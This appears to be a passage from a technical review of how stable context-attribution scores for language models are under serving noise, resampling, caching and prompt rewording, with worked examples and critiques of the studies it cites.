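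Most probabilities look steady because they are close to 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the model's raw outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, was about the same at every probability. The conversion hides it near the ends of the scale. A small error δ in the logit changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$ and the log-probability by about $(1-p)\delta$. For an error of 0.05:

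| Probability of the response | Error in probability | Error in log-probability | Error in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Steady probabilities don't guarantee steady scores, because ContextCite computes scores from logits and AttriBoT from log-probabilities. On the log-probability scale, a decisive source gets a noisier score than an irrelevant one, because removing it leaves the response with a low probability, and small changes in a low probability shift its logarithm a lot. But the decisive source's score is also much larger, so it rarely loses its place at the top.

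Serving noise affects leave-one-out scores more than it affects scores from a surrogate model. If each logit has a serving error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a leave-one-out score on the logit scale has a standard error of 0.14 because it uses two readings. ContextCite spreads the same noise over all its ablations. With 32 ablations and ten sources, the random choice of ablations gives a standard error of 0.44, which serving noise raises only to about 0.442. Leave-one-out can still be more repeatable because it has no random ablations. Its remaining error comes entirely from the server and can be reduced by averaging repeated readings, but not by adding ablations.

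### When the served model changes

Reruns on the same day can't reveal a change in the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's scores repeated exactly within the session, but their correlation with the earlier run was 0.925. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the hosted endpoint between the two dates. For GPT-4o, the drop from 0.953 to 0.891 is on top of the noise already seen in the reruns.

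Chauvin and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. Every hour for over four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the log-probabilities of the reply's first token. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate is constant, an average endpoint has about a 13% chance of a change in any two months. Rates ranged from zero at several providers to 2.2 a year at Fireworks.

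The study of ten providers detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while the leave-one-out scores of both GPT models drifted. These results are compatible because the two studies covered different periods, and the endpoint study flagged a shift only if it exceeded its usual level by at least 12 standard deviations. A smaller change could still reorder segments with similar scores. Google wasn't among the ten providers, so the study provides no evidence about Gemini.

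Using an open-weight model through a hosting service does not prevent such changes, since 34 of the 37 changes affected these models. A provider can change the software, the hardware or the numerical precision while the model's name stays the same. The test can't distinguish these causes, and the two providers that replied to questions about suspected changes declined to give details.

Hourly monitoring with this method costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, which is cheap enough to use alongside attribution. In laboratory tests, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. A tool could send the same short prompt before and after each calculation and store the results with the scores. If a later rerun gave a different ranking, the stored results would help show whether the endpoint had changed between the two runs.

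### Ten repeats of one prompt

In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) ran an entire attribution ten times, including its perturbations, on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" They used 64 perturbations. Their method removes or replaces words in the prompt, has the model write a new answer each time, and measures how far the new answer's meaning is from the original's. A weighted linear surrogate fitted to these distances gives each word a score.

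| Model | Standard deviation of the scores over ten runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.0046 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0331 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct Turbo | 0.0663 |

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gives the most reliable attributions, at least for this prompt. The order of the models may differ on other prompts. The standard deviations are hard to judge without the scores, because 0.0663 is small if the top word leads by 0.5 but large if it leads by 0.05. With ten repeats, the estimated standard deviation of a single score is uncertain by about a quarter of its value.

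The prompt is also unusually easy because its six words have only 64 subsets. If the tool only removed words, 64 different perturbations would cover every subset, and the choice of perturbations would add no noise. The model writes a new answer for every perturbation, so the standard deviations combine variation from the choice of perturbations, text sampling and serving noise. Repeating the calculation with the same 64 perturbations would have separated the effect of choosing perturbations from that of text sampling and serving noise.

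## What changes when the model's response is sampled again?

Most of the reruns described so far scored the same response each time. If the user asks the question again, the model may write a different response, which will have its own scores. Whether the difference in scores counts as error depends on what the user wants to know.

### Two target quantities

A user may want to know which sources led to a particular response, perhaps a wrong one. Temperature and the random seed affected which response the model wrote, but they no longer matter once the text exists. The target quantity is $\tau_i(R)$, the score of source $i$ for response $R$, and sampling other responses doesn't improve the estimate.

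Another user runs the same prompt thousands of times a day and wants to know which sources drive the responses it tends to produce. The target is then an average over responses:

$$\bar\tau_i = \sum_R P_T(R)\,\tau_i(R)$$

Here $P_T(R)$ is the probability that the model generates $R$ at temperature $T$. Scoring one response gives only one sample for estimating this average, however many ablations are used to compute the scores.

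This second target depends on temperature and on other decoding settings, such as top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) explains that each temperature produces its own output probabilities, which determine how often each response appears over many trials. At temperature zero the model always writes the same response, apart from serving noise, so the two targets are the same.

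For leave-one-out on the log-probability scale, the average has a simple meaning. If the responses come from the model's unmodified probabilities (temperature 1, no top-p limit), it is

$$\bar\tau_i = \sum_R p(R \mid C, Q)\,\log\frac{p(R \mid C, Q)}{p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)}$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if removing the source leaves the probability of every response unchanged. The averaged score therefore measures how much a source affects the model's answers overall, but not which answers it makes more likely.

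### A right answer and a wrong one

Suppose a page about another bridge says in sentence 7 that the bridge opened in 1931, and in sentence 15 that it reopened in 1954 after repairs. When a user asks when the bridge opened, the model answers "1931" 70% of the time and "1954" 30% of the time. The share of "1931" falls to 10% without sentence 7 and rises to 95% without sentence 15. These invented numbers give the following leave-one-out scores.

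| Response | Sentence 7, logit | Sentence 15, logit | Sentence 7, log-probability | Sentence 15, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 3.04 | −2.10 | 1.95 | −0.31 |
| "1954" | −3.04 | 2.10 | −1.10 | 1.79 |
| Average at 70/30 | 1.22 | −0.84 | 1.03 | 0.32 |

Sentence 15 has a negative score for the right answer and a positive score for the wrong one, and both scores are correct. A developer trying to fix the wrong answer needs to know that sentence 15 causes the model to write "1954". Averaging the scores across responses hides this, because sentence 15's average on the logit scale is −0.84, which suggests that it only makes the model's answers less likely. If the two answers were equally likely, every logit average would be zero.

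An error bar calculated across responses would also be misleading. Exact leave-one-out always gives sentence 7 a logit score of 3.04 when the answer is "1931" and −3.04 when it is "1954". The standard deviation across responses is 2.8, so a tool might report 1.2 ± 2.8, which looks like an unreliable score. Listing the two answers, how often each occurs, and the scores for each would be more useful.

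Lowering the temperature changes the average without changing either row above it. If the two answers differ in a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "1931" from 70% to 84%. Sentence 7's average logit score then rises from 1.22 to 2.10, and to 3.04 at temperature zero.

### Averaging over sampled responses

To estimate the averaged target, a tool can sample $K$ responses with the settings used in practice, score each one, and take the mean:

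$$\hat{\bar\tau}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\tau_i(R_k)$$

Even if each response's scores are exact, this mean has a standard error of $s_i/\sqrt{K}$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the source's score across responses. In the bridge example, with ten responses, sentence 7's mean score has a standard error of 0.88, which more ablations per response would not reduce.

The sources are the same for every response, so averaging the scores of whole responses is straightforward. Averaging the scores of individual statements is harder, because responses contain different statements. One response may give the bridge's opening date and length, and another its opening date and architect. The tool has to recognise that both give the date, even if the wording differs. The average for the length covers only responses that mention it, so the tool should also report how often they do. A source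 that strongly affects a statement found in 2% of responses has little influence on what most users read.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) matched sentences across responses by clustering, to study which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its final answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. The researchers tested each résumé under four candidate names and generated 500 responses for each combination. For each résumé, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped the reasoning sentences into 32 clusters using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They then continued the reasoning just once from each sentence. A single continuation gives little information about one sentence's effect, but averaging over a cluster gave usable estimates of how much that kind of sentence changed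 the rate of "yes" decisions. For instance, sentences describing the candidate as overqualified lowered that rate.

The same approach could match statements before a tool averages their context attribution scores. But embeddings may place "The bridge opened in 1931" close to "The bridge opened in 1954", since the sentences differ only in the year. A cluster containing both would mix scores of opposite sign. MaxShapley, by Patel and colleagues, uses a language model to split an answer into key points. A tool could do this for every response, then merge only points that make the same claim with the same values. Both steps would depend on a model's judgement, so their results could also vary between runs.

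The same statement can get different scores in different responses, because a fixed-response method scores each statement given the text before it. In the earlier example of the man born in 1990, the context sentence about his birth would get a high score for his age if the response stated his age first.

Reasoning models make this problem worse. Their reasoning may state the answer before the final response begins, so a tool that holds the reasoning fixed will give most sources low scores. The alternative is to have the model reason again for each sample and count its answers. Macar and colleagues did this with a single source, a hint that a professor favoured a particular incorrect option in a multiple-choice question. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. This comparison is leave-one-out applied to answer frequencies. The researchers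 kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. With 100 answers on each side, the difference has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the hint may have had little or no effect on some of the selected questions.

### A new answer for every ablation

Some methods regenerate the answer even when the user wants to explain only one response. These methods work with models that don't reveal token probabilities. They store the model's answer to the full prompt, then have the model answer again under each ablation. The similarity between each new answer and the stored one becomes the value of the context subset that remains, so every measurement includes decoding noise.

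*TokenSHAP* (2024) measures similarity with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. Word overlap can be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. With plain word counts, "The bridge opened in 1931" has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to "The bridge opened in 1954" but only 0.26 to "It was 1931". An ablation that causes a wrong answer could therefore appear to matter less than one that only shortens the answer.

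Two answers to the same prompt also differ when no source has been removed. Ye and Yoganarasimhan measured this variation in summaries of product reviews. They took five queries with five reviews each and had GPT-4o write ten summaries per query at each of four temperatures.

| Temperature | Average similarity of embeddings | Average TF-IDF similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
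| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

For prompts like these at temperature 1, a TF-IDF similarity of 0.38 after removing a review would be no evidence that the review mattered. Short factual answers would probably vary less than these summaries.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this natural variation as a baseline. They sample $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one, then compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and new answers. To judge whether the difference exceeds chance variation, they shuffle all $2k$ answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The shuffling needs no further model calls.

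This test would need 420 answers in total to check the removal of each sentence from a 20-sentence page with $k = 20$. It would miss duplicated facts, as leave-one-out does. It also detects only changes that the similarity measure registers, so Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result doesn't mean the two distributions of answers are identical.

### Redrawing and caching

*llmSHAP* analyses how this noise affects Shapley values. In the usual definition, each subset $S$ has one fixed value. Here the value is random because the tool samples $n$ answers for the subset, converts each to a number, such as its similarity to the stored answer, and takes the average, $h_n(S)$.

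With two sources, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[h(A) - h(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[h(AB) - h(B)]$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12[h(B) - h(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[h(AB) - h(A)]$$

The value of A alone is added in one formula and subtracted in the other, so it should cancel when the scores are summed. If the tool generates a new answer each time it computes this value, the two results differ and don't cancel.

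Suppose the values are 0.2 for the empty context, 0.4 for B alone and 1.0 for both A and B. The measured value for A alone is 0.7 on one draw and 0.5 on another.

| Readings used for A alone | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for A's score, 0.5 for B's score | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 for both (cached) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 for both (cached) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

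Caching stores the result for each subset and reuses it, so the values behave like those of a deterministic model and the usual guarantees of the Shapley value hold again. The full context is worth 0.8 more than the empty one, and only the cached scores add up to that difference. But A leads B by 0.3 with one stored answer and by 0.1 with the other, even though the total is correct in both cases. Rerunning the calculation from the same cache returns the same scores, so the user has to clear the cache to see the variation. *llmSHAP* warns that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use.

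An individual score has the same variance whether answers are cached or redrawn, because each source's formula uses every subset exactly once. Caching does change how the errors of different sources are related. It guarantees a score of zero only to a source whose addition never changes the stored values. A source with no real effect on the model will usually get a non-zero score, because the stored answers with and without it are separate random draws.

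The main statistical advantage of caching is that it needs fewer answers than redrawing, 1,024 instead of 10,240 for ten sources. With the same 10,240 answers, a tool could store the average of ten answers per subset and cut the standard error of each score by a factor of about three.

*llmSHAP* notes that averaging several draws makes scores steadier, but doesn't make them add up if the tool redraws the averages each time it uses them. Storing the averages solves both problems. With more draws, the scores then approach those computed from the expected similarity to the original answer. But the original answer is a single sample, and extra draws under the ablations don't make the scores less dependent on it.

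Extra draws also help more for some subsets than for others. If every reading has independent noise with variance $\omega^2$, an exact Shapley score for $d$ sources has variance

$$\frac{2\omega^2}{d^2}\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{s}^{-1}$$

For ten sources, this gives a standard error of 0.22ω, compared with 1.41ω for leave-one-out. About 86% of the variance comes from four readings: the empty context, the full context, the source alone, and the full context without the source. Across all ten sources, these readings cover 22 different subsets. Drawing ten answers for each of these subsets and one for every other subset would raise the total number of answers from 1,024 to 1,222 and roughly halve the standard error.

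### What the *llmSHAP* experiment measured

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini and a public dataset of diseases and symptoms. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was one source, and the value of a subset was the embedding similarity between the model's answer to that subset and its answer to the full list. The researchers used Shapley values calculated with redrawing as the gold standard and measured how closely three methods that need less computation matched them: cached Shapley values, leave-one-out, and Shapley values calculated within a sliding window of three symptoms. They ran the comparison at temperature 0.2 without a fixed seed, and again at temperature 0 with the seed set to 42.

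As the number of symptoms changed, the cached Shapley values agreed most consistently with the redrawn ones. Agreement fluctuated most for leave-one-out, and the sliding window fell in between. This ordering makes sense because cached and redrawn Shapley values estimate the same quantity.

The results don't measure how noisy the scores are. The gold standard is a noisy estimate, so even a perfect method would not match it exactly. Comparing two independent calculations with redrawn responses would have shown how much agreement was possible. The study covered one model and one kind of short prompt, and *llmSHAP* presents it mainly as an illustration of the theory. The second condition would also have contained some noise from the serving system.

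### Attribution variance by temperature

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested how the grader's temperature affects Shapley values. They kept the summary of each subset fixed and had GPT-4o repeat the grading ten times at each of four temperatures. The variance of the Shapley values was lowest at temperature 0, though still noticeable, slightly higher at 0.1, and much larger at 0.5 and 1.0. Because the summaries were fixed, the test doesn't measure the effect of temperature on them.

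A second experiment measured how much of the noise came from resampling the summary and how much from grading it. For each of the 31 non-empty subsets of five reviews, GPT-4o wrote three summaries and graded each one three times. Grades for the same subset had an average variance of 0.246, or a standard deviation of about half a point. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute 53% of the variance to differences between summaries and 47% to the grading. The 53% is somewhat too high because the average of three grades still contains some grading noise, and correcting for this lowers it to about 44%.

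The choice of four gradings per summary rests on a test with five queries and one summary per subset. In that test, four gradings reduced the variance of the Shapley values from about 0.25 to 0.05, close to the fourfold reduction expected if grading were the only source of noise. When the summaries vary too, the corrected shares imply that four gradings reduce the variance of a subset's value by only about 42%, because grading the same summary again does not average out differences between summaries.

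Their search for the most efficient combination of summaries and gradings shows how hard such variances are to measure. It used one query and six repeats. Going from one summary to two, with two gradings each, should halve the variance, but the measured value fell much further, from 0.151 to 0.032. Much of that drop was probably due to chance.

### Choosing the response to explain

Studies of fixed-response methods still have to choose which response to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* runs each of seven prompts 500 times on each of eight small models, using top-p sampling, and explains the most frequent answer in each case. It also scores the response each model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

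The most frequent answer is a sensible choice when a prompt has a few short answers. If the top two have true shares of 51% and 49%, the less likely one will come first in about a third of sets of 500 samples. Differences in wording can also split the count. A right answer with five wordings, each with a 12% share, would lose to a wrong answer with a single wording and a 40% share. For long responses, most samples may be unique, and the most frequent one may represent very little of what the model writes.

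The paper also offers some evidence that scores for one response are informative about other responses. The researchers replaced each prompt token with plausible alternatives, generated new responses, and counted how many exactly matched the original response. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores produced more varied responses and fewer exact matches than replacing tokens with scores near zero.

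In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested 54 combinations of temperature, top-p, top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) and repetition penalty, each with three seeds. Their method, HETA, scores prompt tokens by combining attention patterns, second derivatives of the log-probability, and the effect of masking each token. They report the largest relative change in three measures of attribution quality, which was always below 1% for HETA and ranged from 2.4% to 4.9% across four models for ContextCite.

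These figures describe the quality measures, not the scores. Two of the measures track how the model's output changes when the input is perturbed according to the scores, and the third compares the credit given to relevant and irrelevant text. Two sets of scores can rank the sources differently and still do equally well on all three measures, especially after averaging over many examples. Relative changes are also hard to interpret when a measure is close to zero, and on GPT-J, ContextCite's values for one measure ranged from −0.22 to 0.03 across the three main datasets.

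The test also does not isolate the effect of decoding. If the three seeds controlled the ablations as well as the decoding, ContextCite's larger changes could come partly from ablation noise. A cleaner test would store the scores themselves, repeat ContextCite with new ablations on the same response, and compare that variation with the differences between responses.

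## What changes when the prompt is reworded?

Rerunning the attribution with the same prompt estimates the same scores again. Rewording the prompt changes the model's output probabilities, so the true score of each source may also change. If the ranking of sources then shifts, the cause may be estimation error, a real change in how the model uses the context, or both.

### Fragile explanation or changed model?

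Suppose a tool ranks sentence 7 of the original bridge page above sentence 12, the photo caption. The user changes "When did the bridge open?" to "What was the bridge's opening date?", and the tool now ranks sentence 12 first. The explanation may be fragile, changing even though the model still relies mainly on sentence 7. The model may also rely more on the caption under the new wording, in which case both rankings are correct.

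Removing the top sources under both wordings tells these two cases apart. The numbers below are invented.

| Fall in the logit after removing | Original wording | New wording, if the explanation is fragile | New wording, if the model has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Sentence 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

For a leave-one-out tool, this test only repeats the original calculation. It is more useful for scores from attention weights, a trained predictor or a surrogate model.

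ContextCite's scores are averages over contexts with about half the sources missing, so random ablations are a closer test of them. The user measures the same new set of ablations under both wordings and fits the surrogate to the difference between the two logits. Each weight then estimates the change in one source's score. Sharing the ablations cancels any part of the remainder common to both wordings. With ten sources, 32 ablations and σ = 1, the standard error of the change would be 0.62 with two separate fits. Shared ablations reduce that standard error to about 0.20 if the remainders under the two wordings have a correlation of 0.9.

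The result can also depend on how the tool removes text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the words an explanation ranked highest preserved a model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one Llama model on a language inference task, the explanation beat the random sets 86% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 43% of the time when those words were replaced with text from other examples. A comparison of wordings should therefore use the same removal method throughout, and preferably be repeated with a second method. It should also include random removals of equal size, because the response may be more sensitive to any deletion under one wording than under the other.

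Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that rewording an input can change which words a model relies on without changing its prediction, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change too. They built a sentiment classifier in two stages. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second receives only those words, so the words used for each prediction are known. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the prediction but changed the selection. With 10% of the words changed, 32% of sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even counting synonyms as matches. With 20% changed, 51% did.

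The search targeted the worst case, so ordinary paraphrases should have smaller effects. But the experiment shows that an unchanged answer is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, especially when there are only two possible answers. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions when testing whether explanations are stable.

### What each change leaves fixed

Studies of prompt sensitivity often group together several different changes.

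| Change | What stays fixed | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | The sources and their order | The new question may call for a different form of answer |
| Rewording a source | The question, the order and the facts | The scored text is different, and a response that quotes the old text becomes less likely |
| Reordering the sources | The question and the text of every source | Words such as "he" or "this" may now refer to something else |
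| Duplicating an instruction | The question and the sources | If the tool also scores instructions, the copies may share credit |

When the sources are reordered, the tool has to match their scores by text rather than position. Otherwise it would compare the first source in one prompt with a different source that comes first in the other.

A paraphrase can also change the request itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as variants only if they share the same task, inserted content and answer format. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) used the Jaccard index to compare the sets of products that AI systems recommended. The average overlap between sets was 0.288 when the prompts differed only in synonyms or sentence structure, and 0.135 when the rewording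 added a constraint, such as a region.

### Keeping or regenerating the response

The tool can score the original response under the new wording, or have the model write a new response. Keeping the original response makes the scores easier to compare, but the new wording may make that response unlikely for reasons unrelated to the sources.

Suppose the model answers the original question with "The bridge opened in [year]" 90% of the time. When the question is reworded to ask for the year alone, the model gives a full-sentence answer of this form only 1% of the time. Under either wording, when the model answers in this form, the year is 1931 with probability 0.95 if sentence 7 is present and 0.05 if it is missing. Leave-one-out then gives these scores.

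| Score of sentence 7 | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response, logit | 4.83 | 2.95 |
| Whole response, log-probability | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Year only, logit | 5.89 | 5.89 |

The model uses sentence 7 in the same way under both wordings, yet the sentence's logit score for the whole response falls by 39%. On the log-probability scale, the chance of writing a full sentence cancels out. Scoring only the year, given the words before it, avoids the problem on either scale.

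Regenerating the response after rewording the prompt avoids scoring text the model was unlikely to produce, but the two sets of scores may then explain different answers. Keeping only the cases where the answer stays the same excludes the prompts most sensitive to wording. A fuller design scores both the original and regenerated responses under both wordings. Any difference in a given response's true scores between the two wordings must come from the wording.

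### How far scores have moved

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested an attribution method called RISE under paraphrase, duplication and reordering. RISE divides the context into units, such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question. It defines the contribution of unit $C_i$ as

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{-i})$$

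where $T$ is the model's output and $C_{-i}$ is the rest of the context. The symbol $I$ stands for conditional mutual information, which measures how much $C_i$ reveals about the output once everything else is known. RISE divides each contribution by the total, so the scores add up to about 1. Like leave-one-out, it should give exact duplicates a score of zero. Mutual information is an average over many prompts or generation steps, so RISE has to estimate it from a sample.

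The experiments used small open models, mainly GPT-2, and questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Sengupta and colleagues compared attributions only when the model's output stayed the same. They report these results for RISE, with standard deviations across examples.

| Change to the prompt | Rank stability (Spearman) | Top-5 overlap | Splitting of credit between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
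| Duplication | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.04 |
| Paraphrase | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Reordering | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

Stability was lowest under paraphrase, by a small margin. The top-5 overlap is weaker evidence of stability than it appears if the prompts have few units. The paper's worked example has only five, so any two rankings of them would have a top-5 overlap of 1. With six units, two random rankings would share 83% of their top five on average.

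These figures also conflict with the paper's main results table, where RISE has an overall rank stability of 0.31 and a credit-splitting score of 0.50. Neither number could be an average of the three rows above. In the main table, attention weights and a simple removal method both had more stable rankings than RISE (0.68 and 0.81), and attention also split credit less (0.29). Until someone reconciles the two tables, the 0.69 for paraphrase is weak evidence about RISE.

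The paper also interprets the shifts in two incompatible ways. Its main text treats any change in attribution as instability in the explanation if the output stays the same, but its appendix attributes the variation under paraphrase to real changes in how the output depends on the context. Removing the top units under both wordings could have tested which interpretation is right. Sengupta and colleagues removed units only to compare the effect of the two highest-ranked with that of the two lowest-ranked.

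In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied conversations in which a model eventually gave an unsafe response, to identify which user messages (turns) had led to it. Their scores come from MTAG-Probe, a separate neural network that takes the whole conversation as input and estimates whether each user turn contributed to the unsafe response.

To create training labels, the researchers replaced one turn with a neutral sentence, such as a request for a summary, and had the original model continue the conversation. If a judge model rated the new continuation at least 0.40 less unsafe than the original, the turn counted as strong evidence. A model trained on these labels then predicts the scores for a new conversation without repeating the ablations.

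In the paraphrase test, every user turn was reworded, while the assistant's replies and the original labels were kept. The average rank correlation between a conversation's turn scores before and after paraphrasing was 0.419. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding the labelled turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9, a drop of 15.0 points (95% interval 8.9 to 21.5).

The F1 score for locating evidence within turns fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, but this measure had little room to show a change. In a subset of the test conversations, 82% of the scored characters were evidence, so marking every character would have given an F1 score of about 90.

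The correlation of 0.419 describes the probe's sensitivity to wording. It doesn't show whether the model that wrote the unsafe response relied on different turns. Subramanian and colleagues reused the labels from the original conversations, but a milder paraphrase might have stopped a turn from contributing, in which case a lower score would be correct. Repeating the neutral replacements on the paraphrased conversations would show whether this happened. The test conversations average about nine user turns, and those with labelled evidence have about two labelled turns each, so most of each ranking orders turns with little or no known effect. Some of the changes in rank may therefore be unimportant.

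### Reordering the sources

Sources near the top of a prompt often get more credit, but search systems also put the most relevant sources there. *CITECHOICE* (2026) separated the effects of position and relevance for citations in AI search. Models cited the fifth-ranked document 42.3 percentage points less often than the first. When the researchers replayed stored searches with a document moved above its competitor, its citation rate rose by only 7.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9), which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In 56 further pairs, the average effect was zero (interval −5.4 to 5.4). Moves of two or three places seemed to have a larger effect, about 13 points, but this result was exploratory.

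Studies of attribution scores disagree about the effect of position. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated Shapley values for pieces of conflicting evidence after shuffling them. "Evidence 1" received 35% to 59% of the credit with Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the type of conflict, and 27% to 55% with GPT-OSS-20B. Equal shares would be 25% for four pieces and 17% for six. The paper concludes that position bias survives shuffling. That conclusion follows if "Evidence 1" means whichever piece came first in the shuffled prompt. If it means the piece that came first before shuffling, the figures would suggest that content matters more than position.

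The RAG-E experiments in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* suggest a much smaller effect. The researchers shuffled ten retrieved documents, mostly under 100 words long, and correlated each document's Shapley score with its place in the prompt. Across 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and model, the average Spearman correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.24, where a positive value means that earlier documents scored higher. The researchers conclude that the models did not favour early documents in these short contexts.

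There was a small effect, since 17 of the 18 correlations were positive. With ten documents and an independent shuffle for each of 100 queries, an average correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.03 by chance, so 0.24 is much larger than chance would explain. This design also has an advantage over comparing two rankings, because error in the scores is unrelated to a random order and so can weaken the average correlation but can't create one.

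Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources before each model call so that no position has a systematic advantage. The scores then estimate a source's average effect across orders, which may differ from its effect in the user's original order. Shuffling also adds noise to each run because the order changes from call to call.

### The missing rerun

Neither Sengupta and colleagues nor Subramanian and colleagues report rerunning the unchanged prompt as a control for their paraphrase tests. Without that control, a rank correlation of 0.69 could mean that rewording changed the scores substantially or hardly at all.

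A classical formula, the correction for attenuation, shows how much depends on the missing number. It divides the observed correlation by the highest value that rerun noise allows. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between scores under wordings A and B, and let $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ be the correlations between reruns of each. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the true scores is

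$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

The formula is for Pearson correlations and is only a rough guide for ranks. For an observed correlation of 0.69, it gives:

| Correlation between reruns | Implied correlation between true scores |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 |

A rerun of RISE would be informative if it estimated the mutual information from a new sample, because repeating the calculation on the same data might return the same scores.

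The control matters less for MTAG-Probe. A trained network should return almost the same scores each time it reads the same text, so noise between reruns can explain little of the drop to 0.419. To make the labels repeatable, Subramanian and colleagues used software whose results do not depend on batch size, and discarded any trial in which replaying the unchanged conversation did not reproduce it exactly. A more useful control would be to retrain the probe with a different random seed and measure how well the two versions agree on the original wording.

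Research on other model outputs already includes this control. In the product recommendation study, repeating the same prompt gave an overlap of only 0.50 to 0.61. Light paraphrases gave an average overlap of 0.288, which is 0.712 below perfect agreement. Between 55% and 70% of that gap was already present when the prompt was unchanged. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders, measures how often each model gives the same grade on identical prompts before measuring the effect of paraphrasing. One model gave different grades more than a fifth of the time.

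How much of the variation between responses comes from the prompt, rather than from repeated sampling, depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, and repeated sampling from the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. A researcher who collects one response per prompt could mistake much of that 34% for an effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompt changes, treats its estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper bound because it does not separate out variation between runs.

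### Subtracting the rerun variance

To separate the two sources of variation, a researcher can write several versions of the prompt and run the attribution at least twice on each. Suppose there are $K$ wordings with $r$ runs each. For one source, let $s^2_{\text{rerun}}$ be the average variance between runs of the same wording, and $s^2_{\text{means}}$ the variance of the $K$ average scores. Each average still contains some rerun noise, so the estimated variance due to wording is

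$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2_{\text{means}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{rerun}}}{r}$$

Suppose a source's average scores under five wordings, with four runs each, are 3.1, 3.9, 4.3, 3.4 and 4.8. The variance of these averages is 0.465. If a single run has a standard error of 0.44, as in the ten-source example with 32 ablations, the rerun variance is 0.194, and averaging four runs reduces it to 0.048. Subtracting this from 0.465 leaves a variance of about 0.417 due to wording, or a standard deviation of 0.65. With only one run per wording, the expected variance between scores would be 0.61, and nearly a third of it would be ablation noise.

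The reruns have to repeat every random step that differs between wordings. If the tool generates a new response for each paraphrase, it must also generate a new one for each rerun. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) similarly separates the uncertainty in models' answers due to paraphrasing from the uncertainty due to sampling.

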